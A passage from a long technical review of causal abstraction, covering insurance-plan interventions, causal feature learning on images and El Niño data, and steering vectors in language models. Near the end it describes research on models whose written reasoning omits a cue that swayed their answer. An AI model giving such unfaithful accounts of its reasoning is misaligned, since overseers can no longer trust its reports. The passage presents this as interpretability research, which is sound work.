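In Xia and Bareinboim's main example, two companies sell the same three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The approval rate for claims is 90% under plans 1 and 3 and 10% under plan 2. Half of each company's customers have plan 3. At company A, 40% have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2. At company B, 10% have plan 1 and 40% have plan 2.

A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into a single value, "cheap", and asks how giving a customer a cheap plan affects approvals. The approval rate is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2, so giving a cheap plan has no single effect.

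An average over the two plans does have a definite value. If the companies have equally many customers, plans 1 and 2 are equally common in the population, and the average is 0.5. But customers of company A who have a cheap plan have plan 1 in 80% of cases, so for them the average is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

For company B, the proportions are reversed and the average is 0.26.

| What "give a cheap plan" means | Approval rate, company A | Approval rate, company B |
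|---|---|---|
| Always plan 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always plan 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The population's mix | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each company's own mix | 0.74 | 0.26 |

### From one setting to a distribution

Xia and Bareinboim build the last of these options into the high-level model, and call the result a projected abstraction. The construction has four steps:

1. Split the plan into a visible part, which is "cheap" or "expensive", and a hidden part, which records whether a cheap plan is plan 1 or plan 2. Together, the two parts determine the original plan.
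2. Let the company determine the visible part exactly as before, but report only the price category.
3. Treat the hidden part as random, with probabilities equal to the company's own proportions of plans 1 and 2.
4. Let approval depend on both parts, so that the model looks up the approval rate of the plan they jointly specify.

Setting the visible part to "cheap" no longer stands for one low-level intervention. It stands for drawing plan 1 or plan 2 at random and then giving the customer that plan. In general, the probability of choosing a low-level value x to carry out a high-level setting x_H is

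P(x | τ(x) = x_H, the direct causes of x)

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built in this way agrees with the detailed one on every question that can be stated in high-level terms, including questions about individual cases. The agreement depends on interpreting each high-level intervention as this particular random draw.

The construction also changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After plans 1 and 2 are merged, which cheap plan a customer gets still depends on the company, so the high-level graph needs an arrow from company to approval. Without that arrow, the graph would imply that giving a customer a cheap plan has the same effect at both companies, which contradicts the figures of 0.74 and 0.26.

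Xia and Bareinboim tested the need for such arrows on colored images of handwritten digits. The digit influenced the image, and the image determined a color label. They reduced each image to "light" or "dark", then trained neural networks to estimate the effect of shade on the label for a given digit. With the ordinary graph, the networks couldn't learn the right answer. With the extra arrow, the error fell as the sample size grew and was lower than for networks trained on the full images.

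### Choosing the weights

The meaning of "cheap" does not determine these weights, and Xia and Bareinboim consider several alternatives. One could count only the claims that both plans would approve, or all the claims that at least one would approve. If the plans decide independently, these options give 0.09 and 0.91 respectively. Xia and Bareinboim reject such extremes because a practitioner who asks about cheap plans is unlikely to mean either.

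Giving each customer whichever cheap plan they would have had anyway is more appealing, but it doesn't specify what to do with customers who would have had the expensive plan. After an intervention, nobody can normally observe which plan a customer would otherwise have had, so using that information would introduce hidden common causes into the high-level model and make effects harder to estimate from data.

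Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) defines a coarse-grained intervention as an average over a set of detailed ones. Weighting them equally is simple and gives 0.5 here. Xia and Bareinboim object that equal weights make little sense if one plan is far more common than the other. Using the population's proportions would fix that, but it would still give 0.5 for both companies, even though a customer of company A is much more likely to end up with plan 1. Xia and Bareinboim therefore let the weights depend on the direct causes of the merged variable, here the company.

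Recorded causes aren't always enough to set the weights. Suppose the data record each person's hospital instead of their insurer, and people choose hospitals that their insurer covers. The data could look the same, with hospitals in place of insurers. But the hospital doesn't cause the plan, so weights based only on recorded causes would return to 0.5 for everyone. Xia and Bareinboim therefore also let the weights depend on hidden causes that the merged variable shares with other variables.

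The adopted weights suit an intervention that leaves existing habits unchanged. If a regulator banned expensive plans and each company kept recommending cheap ones in the same proportions, 0.74 and 0.26 would be sensible predictions. But an employer who picks one cheap plan for all its staff will have an approval rate of 0.9 or 0.1, so neither prediction would be good for that employer.

Researchers who test simplified models face the same choice. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) samples one detailed state from all those that match each high-level setting. In a separate test, it substitutes random noise for detailed variables that the high-level model leaves out, to see whether they matter. The score for a simplified model therefore depends in part on how the researchers sample.

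### Declaring the method and measuring the error

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, leave the weights to the modeler. They point out that there are several ways to make a room thermometer show a given temperature, such as holding a lighter next to it or taping the needle in place. A model that includes only the reading cannot distinguish between them. They therefore require anyone who simplifies a model to specify three things:

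- which low-level variables each high-level variable covers;
- how to compute the high-level value from the low-level ones;
- an intervention kernel, which gives the probability of each low-level way to carry out each high-level intervention.

For total cholesterol, the kernel could include only a few diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL. Rubenstein and colleagues can also exclude unwanted interventions, such as heating a gas by giving one molecule an extremely high speed. But unlike a kernel, a list of permitted interventions doesn't show which are more likely.

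To measure the error of a simplified model, Rischel and Weichwald draw a low-level intervention from the kernel, run the detailed model, and summarize the result. They then compare the distribution of these summaries with the one the simplified model predicts. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if you can always tell from a single observation which distribution it came from. The overall error is the largest distance across all high-level interventions, including no intervention.

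We can apply this to a model that contains only the price category and the approval, with an approval rate of 0.5 for cheap plans. Suppose the modeler declares that "give a cheap plan" always means plan 1. The detailed model then predicts an approval rate of 0.9, and the error is about 0.38. Changing the simple model's rate to 0.9 corrects its prediction for the intervention but makes it wrong about people who already have cheap plans. Only half of their claims are approved, and the error is about 0.27.

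If the modeler instead declares an even mix of plans 1 and 2, a rate of 0.5 is correct both with and without intervention, so the error is zero even though the plans differ as much as before. Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when one high-level intervention covers low-level ones with substantially different effects, but their formula averages over those effects before making the comparison. A small error therefore means that the simple model predicts the declared mix well, but the methods in the mix may still differ substantially in their effects.

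Rischel and Weichwald chose the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure error because modelers often simplify in stages. In one of their examples, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, and a modeler removes the influence of one and then the other. With the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that, with this distance, the combined error never exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The same guarantee would help an analyst who first reduces a network's activations to features and then reduces the features to a concept.

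### Averages that change places as cause and effect

So far, the method of intervention has changed the size of an effect. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, show that it can also change which variable is the cause. In their example, X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂. Each effect copies its cause, so adding 2 to the cause adds 2 to the effect. One high-level variable is the average of X₁ and X₂, and the other is the average of Y₁ and Y₂.

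| Action | Change in the X average | Change in the Y average |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to X₁ | +1 | +1 |
| Add 2 to X₂ | +1 | 0 |
| Add 2 to Y₁ | 0 | +1 |
| Add 2 to Y₂ | +1 | +1 |

Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ finds that raising the X average raises the Y average, but raising the Y average does not raise the X average, and concludes that X causes Y. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ concludes that Y causes X. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₂ concludes that each average causes the other, and someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₁ concludes that neither affects the other.

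An experimenter who can change both X₁ and X₂ can produce any change in the Y average while raising the X average by the same amount. Adding 2 + c to X₁ and subtracting c from X₂ raises the X average by 1 and changes the Y average by 1 + c/2. If c is −4, the Y average falls by 1. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available.

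They propose to make this dependence explicit by starting from a list of elementary actions. They define X as a cause of Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes that relation.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove a red ball. Swaps change both counts but keep the total fixed, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the red count. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would be reversed, even though the swaps would be the same. They admit that this may be worrying, but think it is unavoidable when the physical mechanism doesn't determine which variable an action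 targets.

In the example with averages, however, the mechanism does determine the causal direction among the original four variables. The direction is uncertain only because the variables were averaged, so separating the averages into their components removes the uncertainty. In a neural network, earlier layers affect later ones within a single pass, so the problem doesn't arise if each concept variable belongs to one layer. It could still arise if one concept combines activations from layers both before and after those of another.

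### When the mix changes

Declaring a mix gives an ambiguous intervention a definite effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that if several low-level values share a high-level value, carrying out a high-level intervention "requires an additional selection rule". A declared mix is such a rule, and once researchers publish it, others can repeat the experiment and should get the same number.

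But the number belongs to the mix as much as to the plans, just as the result of the imagined cholesterol trial depended on how many patients reached medium through HDL. Xia and Bareinboim calculate the overall effect when company A has 70% of the customers instead of half. Using each company's own mix, it is

0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596

The effect of giving a cheap plan has risen from 0.5 to almost 0.6, although neither plan has changed and both companies recommend the same plans as before. The shift in customers does not affect the separate figures for the two companies, 0.74 and 0.26. This is a practical advantage of letting the weights depend on the company. The separate figures would still change if the companies changed their recommendations. For example, if company A began to offer plans 1 and 2 equally often, its figure would fall from 0.74 to 0.5.

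*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) builds this dependence into the definition of an abstraction. It evaluates a simplified model relative to stated sets of interventions and environments, where an environment is a distribution of the background factors outside the model. A simplified model that matches well in one environment may therefore not match well in another.

Reporting the whole range of effects, one of the options that Spirtes and Scheines consider for total cholesterol, shows how much the mix matters. With the actual plans, changing the mix can move the result by as much as 80 percentage points. If plan 2 approved 88% of claims instead of 10%, changing the mix could move the result by at most two points, and "give a cheap plan" would be precise enough for most purposes. An analyst who averages over many edits to a network can also report the range of effects, but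 it will cover only the edits the analyst tried.

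## Building variables from their effects: image bars and El Niño

Causal feature learning derives a high-level variable, rather than using a declared mix to repair one that someone has already chosen. The researcher decides what to measure and which outcome matters, then groups the measured states by their effect on that outcome. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) introduced the method for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. The low-level variables in images are pixels, and it is often unclear which patterns of pixels affect a viewer's behavior.

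### The causal partition

Let I be the full low-level state of a system, such as an image, and let T be the outcome. Two states i and j belong to the same causal class if setting the system to either one gives the same distribution of the outcome:

P(T | do(I := i)) = P(T | do(I := j))

The classes together make up the causal partition, and the derived variable C records which class the current state belongs to.

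An intervention on C has a well-defined effect on T because all states in a class give the same distribution of T by definition. An experimenter can therefore set C to c by choosing any state in class c. A coarser grouping would lose this property because it would put states with different effects under one value. Splitting a class would only add a distinction that makes no difference to T.

In Spirtes and Scheines' example, we can group the four combinations of HDL and LDL into classes by their risk of heart disease. When HDL and LDL have opposing effects, the risks are 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. These all differ, so each combination is its own class, and no coarser variable has a determinate effect on heart disease. When the effects match, the risks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The two combinations with a risk of 0.3 share a class, and the three classes are low, medium and high total cholesterol.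 If the outcome is Disease 1 instead, there are two classes, which correspond to low and high HDL.

### Horizontal and vertical bars

A feature of an image can predict an outcome without affecting it. In the main example of the 2014 paper, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. The image has a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads and a horizontal bar if the second does. The horizontal bar makes a certain behavior more likely in whoever sees the image. The first coin landing heads also makes the behavior more likely, but not through the image.

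Suppose the behavior has a probability of 0.1 when both coins land tails, heads on the first coin adds 0.3, and a horizontal bar adds 0.4.

| Bars in the image | Observed rate of the behavior | Rate when an experimenter supplies the image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The coin lands heads half the time whether or not the experimenter draws a vertical bar, so the rate without a horizontal bar is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25 in both cases.

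The observational partition groups images by their observed rates and has four classes. The causal partition has only two, so C is whether the image contains a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate and compare it to a barometer, which predicts the weather even though moving the needle does not change the weather. The needle may still be a visual cause of a different outcome, such as someone packing an umbrella.

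A cause and a spurious correlate can involve the same pixels, for example if one is the average brightness of the image and the other is a shape in it. The 2014 paper therefore requires an intervention on C to leave the spurious correlate unchanged, though it notes that this is sometimes impossible. The group's 2016 paper drops the requirement. Dropping it makes no difference if only the effect on T matters, because every image in a class has the same effect on T.

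### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal partition directly would require an experiment on every possible image, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. The Causal Coarsening Theorem offers a shortcut. Under the theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, so it may merge observational classes but doesn't divide them.

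A researcher can therefore group images into classes by their observed rates, run an experiment on one image from each class, and merge the classes whose tested images have the same effect. Four experiments are enough for the example with bars.

"Almost always" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a line drawn across a square, which take up none of its area. This is true because two images with different effects can have the same observed rate only if the probabilities in the model satisfy a particular polynomial equation, and the solutions to such an equation fill no volume in the space of possible models.

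There are exceptions. If the first coin added 0.4 to the probability instead of 0.3, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed rate of 0.5, but their effects would be 0.3 and 0.7. A researcher who tested only one kind of image would assign the wrong effect to the other. Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally strongly correlated with the behavior. If the correlations were exactly equal, their own example would be an exception.

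The 2014 theorem takes the observational classes as given, and in that form it seems too strong. Suppose we know that the two single-bar images have the same observed rate. Then their effects are equal only if images with no bars and images with both bars also have the same rate, which would be a further coincidence.

Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, use a 2017 version of the theorem that avoids this problem. It instead takes as given which states have the same effect and which states are equally likely under every value of the hidden cause. Under those assumptions, states with different effects almost never have the same observed rate. Researchers therefore have reason to expect that a class they find in data is causally uniform, but they can check this only by experimenting on several of its members.

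Chalupka and colleagues also tested whether a learned variable could guide edits. They trained a small neural network on images of bars to predict each image's effect, then used it to find the smallest edit that should switch the behavior on or off. At first, almost 40% of the edits failed. The researchers added the edited images to the training data, labeled with their true effects, and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, about 6% of edits failed, and the network had learned to change the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one.

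### Learning causes and effects together

In their 2016 paper, Chalupka and colleagues extended the method to complicated outcomes, such as recordings from many neurons. The extended method also groups detailed outcomes into classes. Two outcomes belong to the same class if they are equally likely under every manipulation of the cause.

The researchers simulated 100 neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons did not respond to the image and fired in a separate rhythm half the time. The researchers generated 10,000 images, 2,500 each with only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both or neither, and simulated one recording per image. They also shuffled the order of the neurons so that the algorithm had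 no information about which ones responded to the images.

The algorithm works in five steps:

1. Estimate the probability of every recording in the data given every image. Each image has only one recording, so this relies on similar images having similar effects.
2. Describe each image by its list of probabilities across recordings, and each recording by its list of probabilities across images.
3. Cluster the images by their lists and the recordings by theirs, using more clusters than necessary.
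4. Count how often each cluster of recordings follows each cluster of images, and merge clusters with similar counts.
5. Train classifiers that assign new images and recordings to the resulting classes.

Causal feature learning recovered the four types of image and four types of response (pulse, rhythm, both or neither), with probabilities close to the true ones. Ordinary clustering of the recordings would have split each type of response in two according to the rhythm of the irrelevant neurons. Causal feature learning did not make this split because that rhythm was equally common after every image.

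If a researcher is interested only in the pulse, the four types of image reduce to two, with and without a horizontal bar. "Contains a vertical bar" would be ambiguous for this outcome, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar, and never if it doesn't. Chalupka and colleagues use the term "subsidiary cause" for a variable, like the horizontal bar, that has a determinate effect on part of the outcome. They state that almost all systems have no subsidiary causes, and regard finding them as strong evidence of separate physical mechanisms.

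### Recovering El Niño

El Niño is a recurring climate pattern in which surface water in the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. During La Niña, this water becomes unusually cold. Winds from the east normally push surface water westward, and cold water rises near South America to replace it. When these winds weaken, less cold water rises. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines El Niño as a three-month average surface water temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one part of the Pacific.

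Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*, tested whether El Niño could be found in detailed measurements without using this definition. They used 13,140 pairs of maps of a band along the equator, from 1979 to 2014. One map in each pair showed the west–east wind at 495 grid points, and the other showed the sea surface temperature. The maps were overlapping weekly averages from a climate model fitted to the available observations.

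Estimating probabilities for such large maps is difficult, so the researchers simplified the algorithm. They trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, then sorted the wind maps into four clusters by these predictions. They then measured how close each temperature map was to those that occurred with each wind cluster, and sorted the temperature maps into four clusters by these distances.

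Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this shortcut. The network predicts only an average, and two wind patterns with the same average temperature map could differ in how often they produce extremes. The researchers judged the shortcut less risky than estimating the full probabilities.

Two of the four temperature clusters resembled El Niño and La Niña. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño cluster exceeded the 0.5°C threshold, and about 85% of those in the La Niña cluster were more than 0.5°C below normal. The table shows how often each temperature cluster occurred with each wind cluster.

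| Unusual wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the east, at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| From the west, at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| From the east, north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| From the east, south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

"Cold" and "warm" refer to the water near the American coast. El Niño occurred only with unusual westerly winds at the equator, which agrees with the standard account.

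The researchers tried a simpler standard algorithm, k-means, which groups maps by how similar they look. With between 4 and 16 clusters, it never identified El Niño and La Niña as precisely as causal feature learning did. Clustering the wind and temperature maps jointly didn't recover them either.

When the researchers randomly re-paired the wind and temperature maps, causal feature learning no longer found El Niño or La Niña, and all four wind clusters had nearly the same temperature probabilities. The original result therefore depended on the relation between wind and temperature, not only on how common each temperature pattern was.

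The researchers chose the number of clusters rather arbitrarily, as they acknowledge. With two or three, the method couldn't separate El Niño and La Niña from other patterns. With more than four, it subdivided the original clusters.

It is less certain how far the clusters are causal. The data are purely observational, and the coarsening theorem applies only to systems without feedback, whereas sea temperature also affects the wind. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest experiments in climate models, such as switching the wind from one cluster to another and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely. They also claim that two wind maps in the same cluster are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature clusters, but their evidence doesn't support that guarantee, because the system has feedback and the clusters are approximate. The study does show that a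 variable defined by its relation to the winds can match one that climate scientists had already found useful.

### What the analyst still chooses

Causal feature learning still depends on the analyst's choices, but the analyst chooses the measurements, the outcome, the tolerance for differences and the range of manipulations instead of the high-level variable.

A partition can only group the states that someone has measured. If blood tests recorded only total cholesterol, no algorithm could use them to separate people with high HDL from people with high LDL. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the measurements don't already mix states with different effects, and leave open what happens when they do.

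The choice of outcome matters just as much. The vertical bar caused the neural rhythm but was only spuriously correlated with the viewer's behavior. In a neural network, a narrow outcome can also make the derived variable trivial. If the outcome is the answer of the two-neuron network that computes "p and q", the causal partition divides the activations into those that lead to "true" and those that lead to "false". An intervention on this variable is determinate, but the variable only distinguishes the two answers, not how the network represents p or q.

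With a richer outcome, such as a language model's probabilities for every possible next token, two activation vectors so rarely have exactly the same effect that nearly every vector would be its own class. Chalupka and colleagues recognize that exact equality of effects is, in general, a measure-zero coincidence. In their view, scientists who use high-level variables presuppose that the equality holds at least approximately.

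The analyst therefore has to set a tolerance, which affects what the variable means. When HDL and LDL have opposing effects on heart disease, the two closest risks are 0.3 (both high) and 0.4 (both low). A tolerance of 0.1 merges these two combinations and keeps the others separate. The resulting variable is the balance between HDL and LDL, which makes more medical sense here than their sum.

A tolerance of 0.2 is harder to apply because it allows grouping 0.1 with 0.3 and 0.3 with 0.4, but 0.1 and 0.4 are too far apart. The definition of a class doesn't determine how to group these three values, so the result depends on the clustering algorithm.

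Restricting the manipulations can also make a coarse variable valid. If every available treatment that produces medium cholesterol does so by raising HDL, no treatment produces the combination of low HDL and high LDL. Total cholesterol then has three levels with risks of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and its effect is well defined even though HDL and LDL have opposing effects. This no longer holds once someone introduces a treatment that raises LDL alone.

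The partition is based on distributions over a whole population, so states in the same class can still lead to different results in a particular case, just as the insurance plans approve different claims at the same rate.

### Variables for an agent with goals

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that the causal partition does not reflect how people want to use a variable. In their example, someone can smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke.

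| Choice | Death before 50 | 50s or 60s | 70s or 80s | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The strict causal partition separates the two kinds of smoking, although the outcome probabilities under them never differ by more than 0.004. It also merges death before 50 with death after 90, because the two are equally likely under each choice. For most purposes, it would be better to merge the two kinds of smoking and separate the early and late deaths.

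A tolerance can deal with the brands, and the 2016 algorithm already merges clusters with similar effects. The objection about age at death is stronger because the two outcomes have exactly equal probabilities, so any tolerance would still merge them. A partition based only on probabilities can't represent how much people care whether they die at 45 or 95.

Kinney and Watson therefore add a utility function, which measures how much an agent values each combination of choice and outcome. They merge two outcomes if the agent values them equally under every choice, and they divide the choices into those with the highest expected utility and the rest. With the utilities in their example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, compared with 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands. They merge the two kinds of smoking because neither has the highest expected utility.

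They also re-analyzed the El Niño data for an imaginary agent that strongly prefers water at 26°C. They found one wind pattern that mattered, an extreme form of the westerly wind associated with El Niño, instead of four distinct patterns. They expect the criticism that such a method merely repeats the agent's interests, and reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals.

This version gives up the property that made the causal partition attractive, that all states in a class have the same effect. Suppose a doctor wants to minimize heart disease when HDL and LDL have opposing effects. The best combination is high HDL and low LDL, which has a risk of 0.1. The other three are all classed as "not the best", though their risks range from 0.3 to 0.8. Setting the variable to "not the best" is therefore as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol to medium. Kinney and Watson's variables are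 suited to choosing the best action, but not to predicting the effects of the others.

### Social science and unsupervised abstraction

The original group now offers its method as a software package, CFL. Huang and colleagues applied causal feature learning to social science, where outcomes such as income are often continuous. They divided the outcome into bins and compared the probability of each bin, so the result depends on where the bins begin and end. They also set the number of clusters themselves.

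One of their datasets came from a randomized job-training program. Many untrained participants under about 20 fell into the same cluster as trained participants of that age, which suggested that training had little effect on their earnings. A conventional regression also found larger gains for older participants. Huang and colleagues warn that such an interpretation requires random assignment, because otherwise people with better prospects might be less likely to enter the program.

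Huang and colleagues' second dataset covered 3,347 people in an experiment with free newspaper subscriptions. In the original analysis, both the liberal *Washington Post* and the more conservative *Washington Times* seemed to make readers more liberal, though the estimates were not statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced the participants' background characteristics with learned clusters, the *Times* instead seemed to make readers more conservative, but with such uncertain estimates, the change of sign could easily be noise.

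Huang and colleagues also extend the theory to approximate partitions, in which large subsets of a class have roughly the same average effect. A few states can still differ greatly from the rest of their class, so an approximate partition isn't enough to make an intervention determinate.

Some newer work defines the high-level variable differently. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) treats a group of low-level variables as a list and defines an intervention on the group as setting every variable in it. This removes the ambiguity, but the experimenter still has to specify a value for each one. *QCC-WM* (2026) learns high-level variables for predicting how a visual scene changes after an action.

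Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, address neural networks more directly. Researchers usually propose an algorithm and test whether a network implements it, but this is difficult when nobody knows how to solve the task, as with protein folding. Saulus and colleagues instead look for a small number of hidden factors that carry the influence of some neurons to others. They prove that if a network has this structure, a model containing only the factors correctly predicts the high-level results of setting individual neurons.

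One way to recover the factors from data is to assume that each has at least two "anchors", one neuron that influences only that factor and another that is influenced only by it. Under further standard assumptions, the pattern of connections is then unique except for the order of the factors. The factors' values are less certain, because rescaling a factor may leave every neuron's behavior unchanged.

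In simulations where theory predicted recovery up to such a rescaling, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in their 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on a more flexible measure that ranges from 0 to 1, though unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may not have checked for 2 and 3 separately, or the algorithm may have missed the check for 3.

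The proof starts from a change to particular neurons and derives the change to the factors. An analyst who wants to set a factor to a chosen value has to work backward from the factor to the neurons, and several combinations of neuron changes may produce that value. These combinations can have different effects if some of the neurons also feed other factors. Saulus and colleagues also have to specify the number of factors in advance, and they leave testing whether changing a discovered factor reliably changes a network's behavior for future work.

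## Steering vectors: different edits under one concept name

Two analysts who build "formality" vectors from different prompts, or by different methods, may get vectors that point in quite different directions. If both vectors have the same effect, we learn only that the direction isn't unique. If their effects differ, "make the model more formal" is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to medium". The two cases are easy to confuse because the vectors look different in both.

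### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the measured outcome depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.20. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.) Even vectors at right angles can have the same effect, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) both add 1 to the first coordinate. If the outcome also depended on the second coordinate, all four vectors would have different effects, because they change that coordinate by 0, 5, 1 and −1.

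Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning to language models. Their outcome is the list of logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activations changes the logits. Steering then changes the logits by approximately αJv. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

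J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v + v₀ steers exactly as v does, to this approximation. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. If the null space contains any v₀ other than zero, it also contains every multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many steering vectors equivalent to v.

The argument is correct, but its approximation works only for weak steering, because the error grows with α². J may also have no strict null space. A model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and only a few thousand activation coordinates, so every direction could affect the output at least slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on J's effective rank, which ignores directions with very little influence, but a large enough multiple of such a direction would have a noticeable effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to be invisible on every prompt of interest.

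### Adding random vectors

To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for a lot of the trait and the other for little. The steering vector v was the average difference in activations between the paired prompts at the middle layer. They drew random unit vectors orthogonal to v, then steered the models on 100 other prompts with v alone and with v plus a random vector. Pretrained classifiers scored the resulting text for the trait.

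The comparison uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Both are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, so the researchers call the vectors behaviorally equivalent. But in a test with 50 random vectors per trait, the mean exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model, and reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen.

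These numbers are hard to interpret without the length of v, which the paper doesn't state. Adding a vector of length one at right angles to v turns it by only about 6 degrees if v has length 10, which shouldn't change the text, but by 45 degrees if v has length one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling each direction to length one and setting its strength relative to the typical length of the activations at that layer.

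Random vectors are also a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a random vector of length one typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. Even if the formality score depended on exactly one direction, adding a random vector would almost always change the score very little. The vectors v and v + v₀ would then appear equivalent in the test, even though the model has a unique formality direction in the sense most people care about.

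It is also unclear whether v itself changed the scores, because the text gives no scores for unsteered output in these comparisons. A d of 0.12 is negligible if steering moves the scores by a full standard deviation, but it is most of the effect if steering moves them by only 0.15 standard deviations. In an earlier version of the paper, which scored formality, politeness and humor by simpler word-based rules, steering with the random vector alone achieved between 96% and 101% of the "efficacy" of v in the tests with ten random vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath took this as further evidence of equivalence, but their theory predicts a figure near zero, because a vector in the null space should have no effect by itself. The most likely explanation is that neither vector moved the scores much.

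The same version says that equivalent vectors should produce highly correlated scores. The correlations in those tests ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Randomness in the generated text could explain some of the low correlation, but the tests provide little evidence that the two edits affect individual prompts in the same way.

Measurements of the logits also count against the null-space explanation. An added vector as long as v shifted the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering did, whereas a null-space vector would not have shifted them at all. The earlier version estimates that only 20–25% of a random vector lies in the null space, and suggests that the rest causes scattered changes that don't add up to a change in meaning. That seems plausible, but then the vectors are equivalent only in the formality score a classifier gives, and they still produce different next-token probabilities.

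Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of extracting a vector: taking the average difference between prompt pairs, and taking the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while d never exceeded 0.26 in absolute value. The lowest cosine similarity was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19.

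But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could equally well have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. If steering in one direction makes text more positive, we would normally expect steering in the opposite direction to make it more negative, so at most one of the two signs should match the other method. Similar scores are much less surprising if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

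### Interchangeable vectors that change behavior

Better evidence comes from experiments in which steering clearly works. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They wanted the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning, and built steering vectors for this in four ways:

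- subtract the average activations on reasoning that ignores the cue from those on reasoning that mentions it;
- do the same with reasoning written from templates;
- use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model likely to mention the particular cue;
- use gradient descent with a target text that only resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

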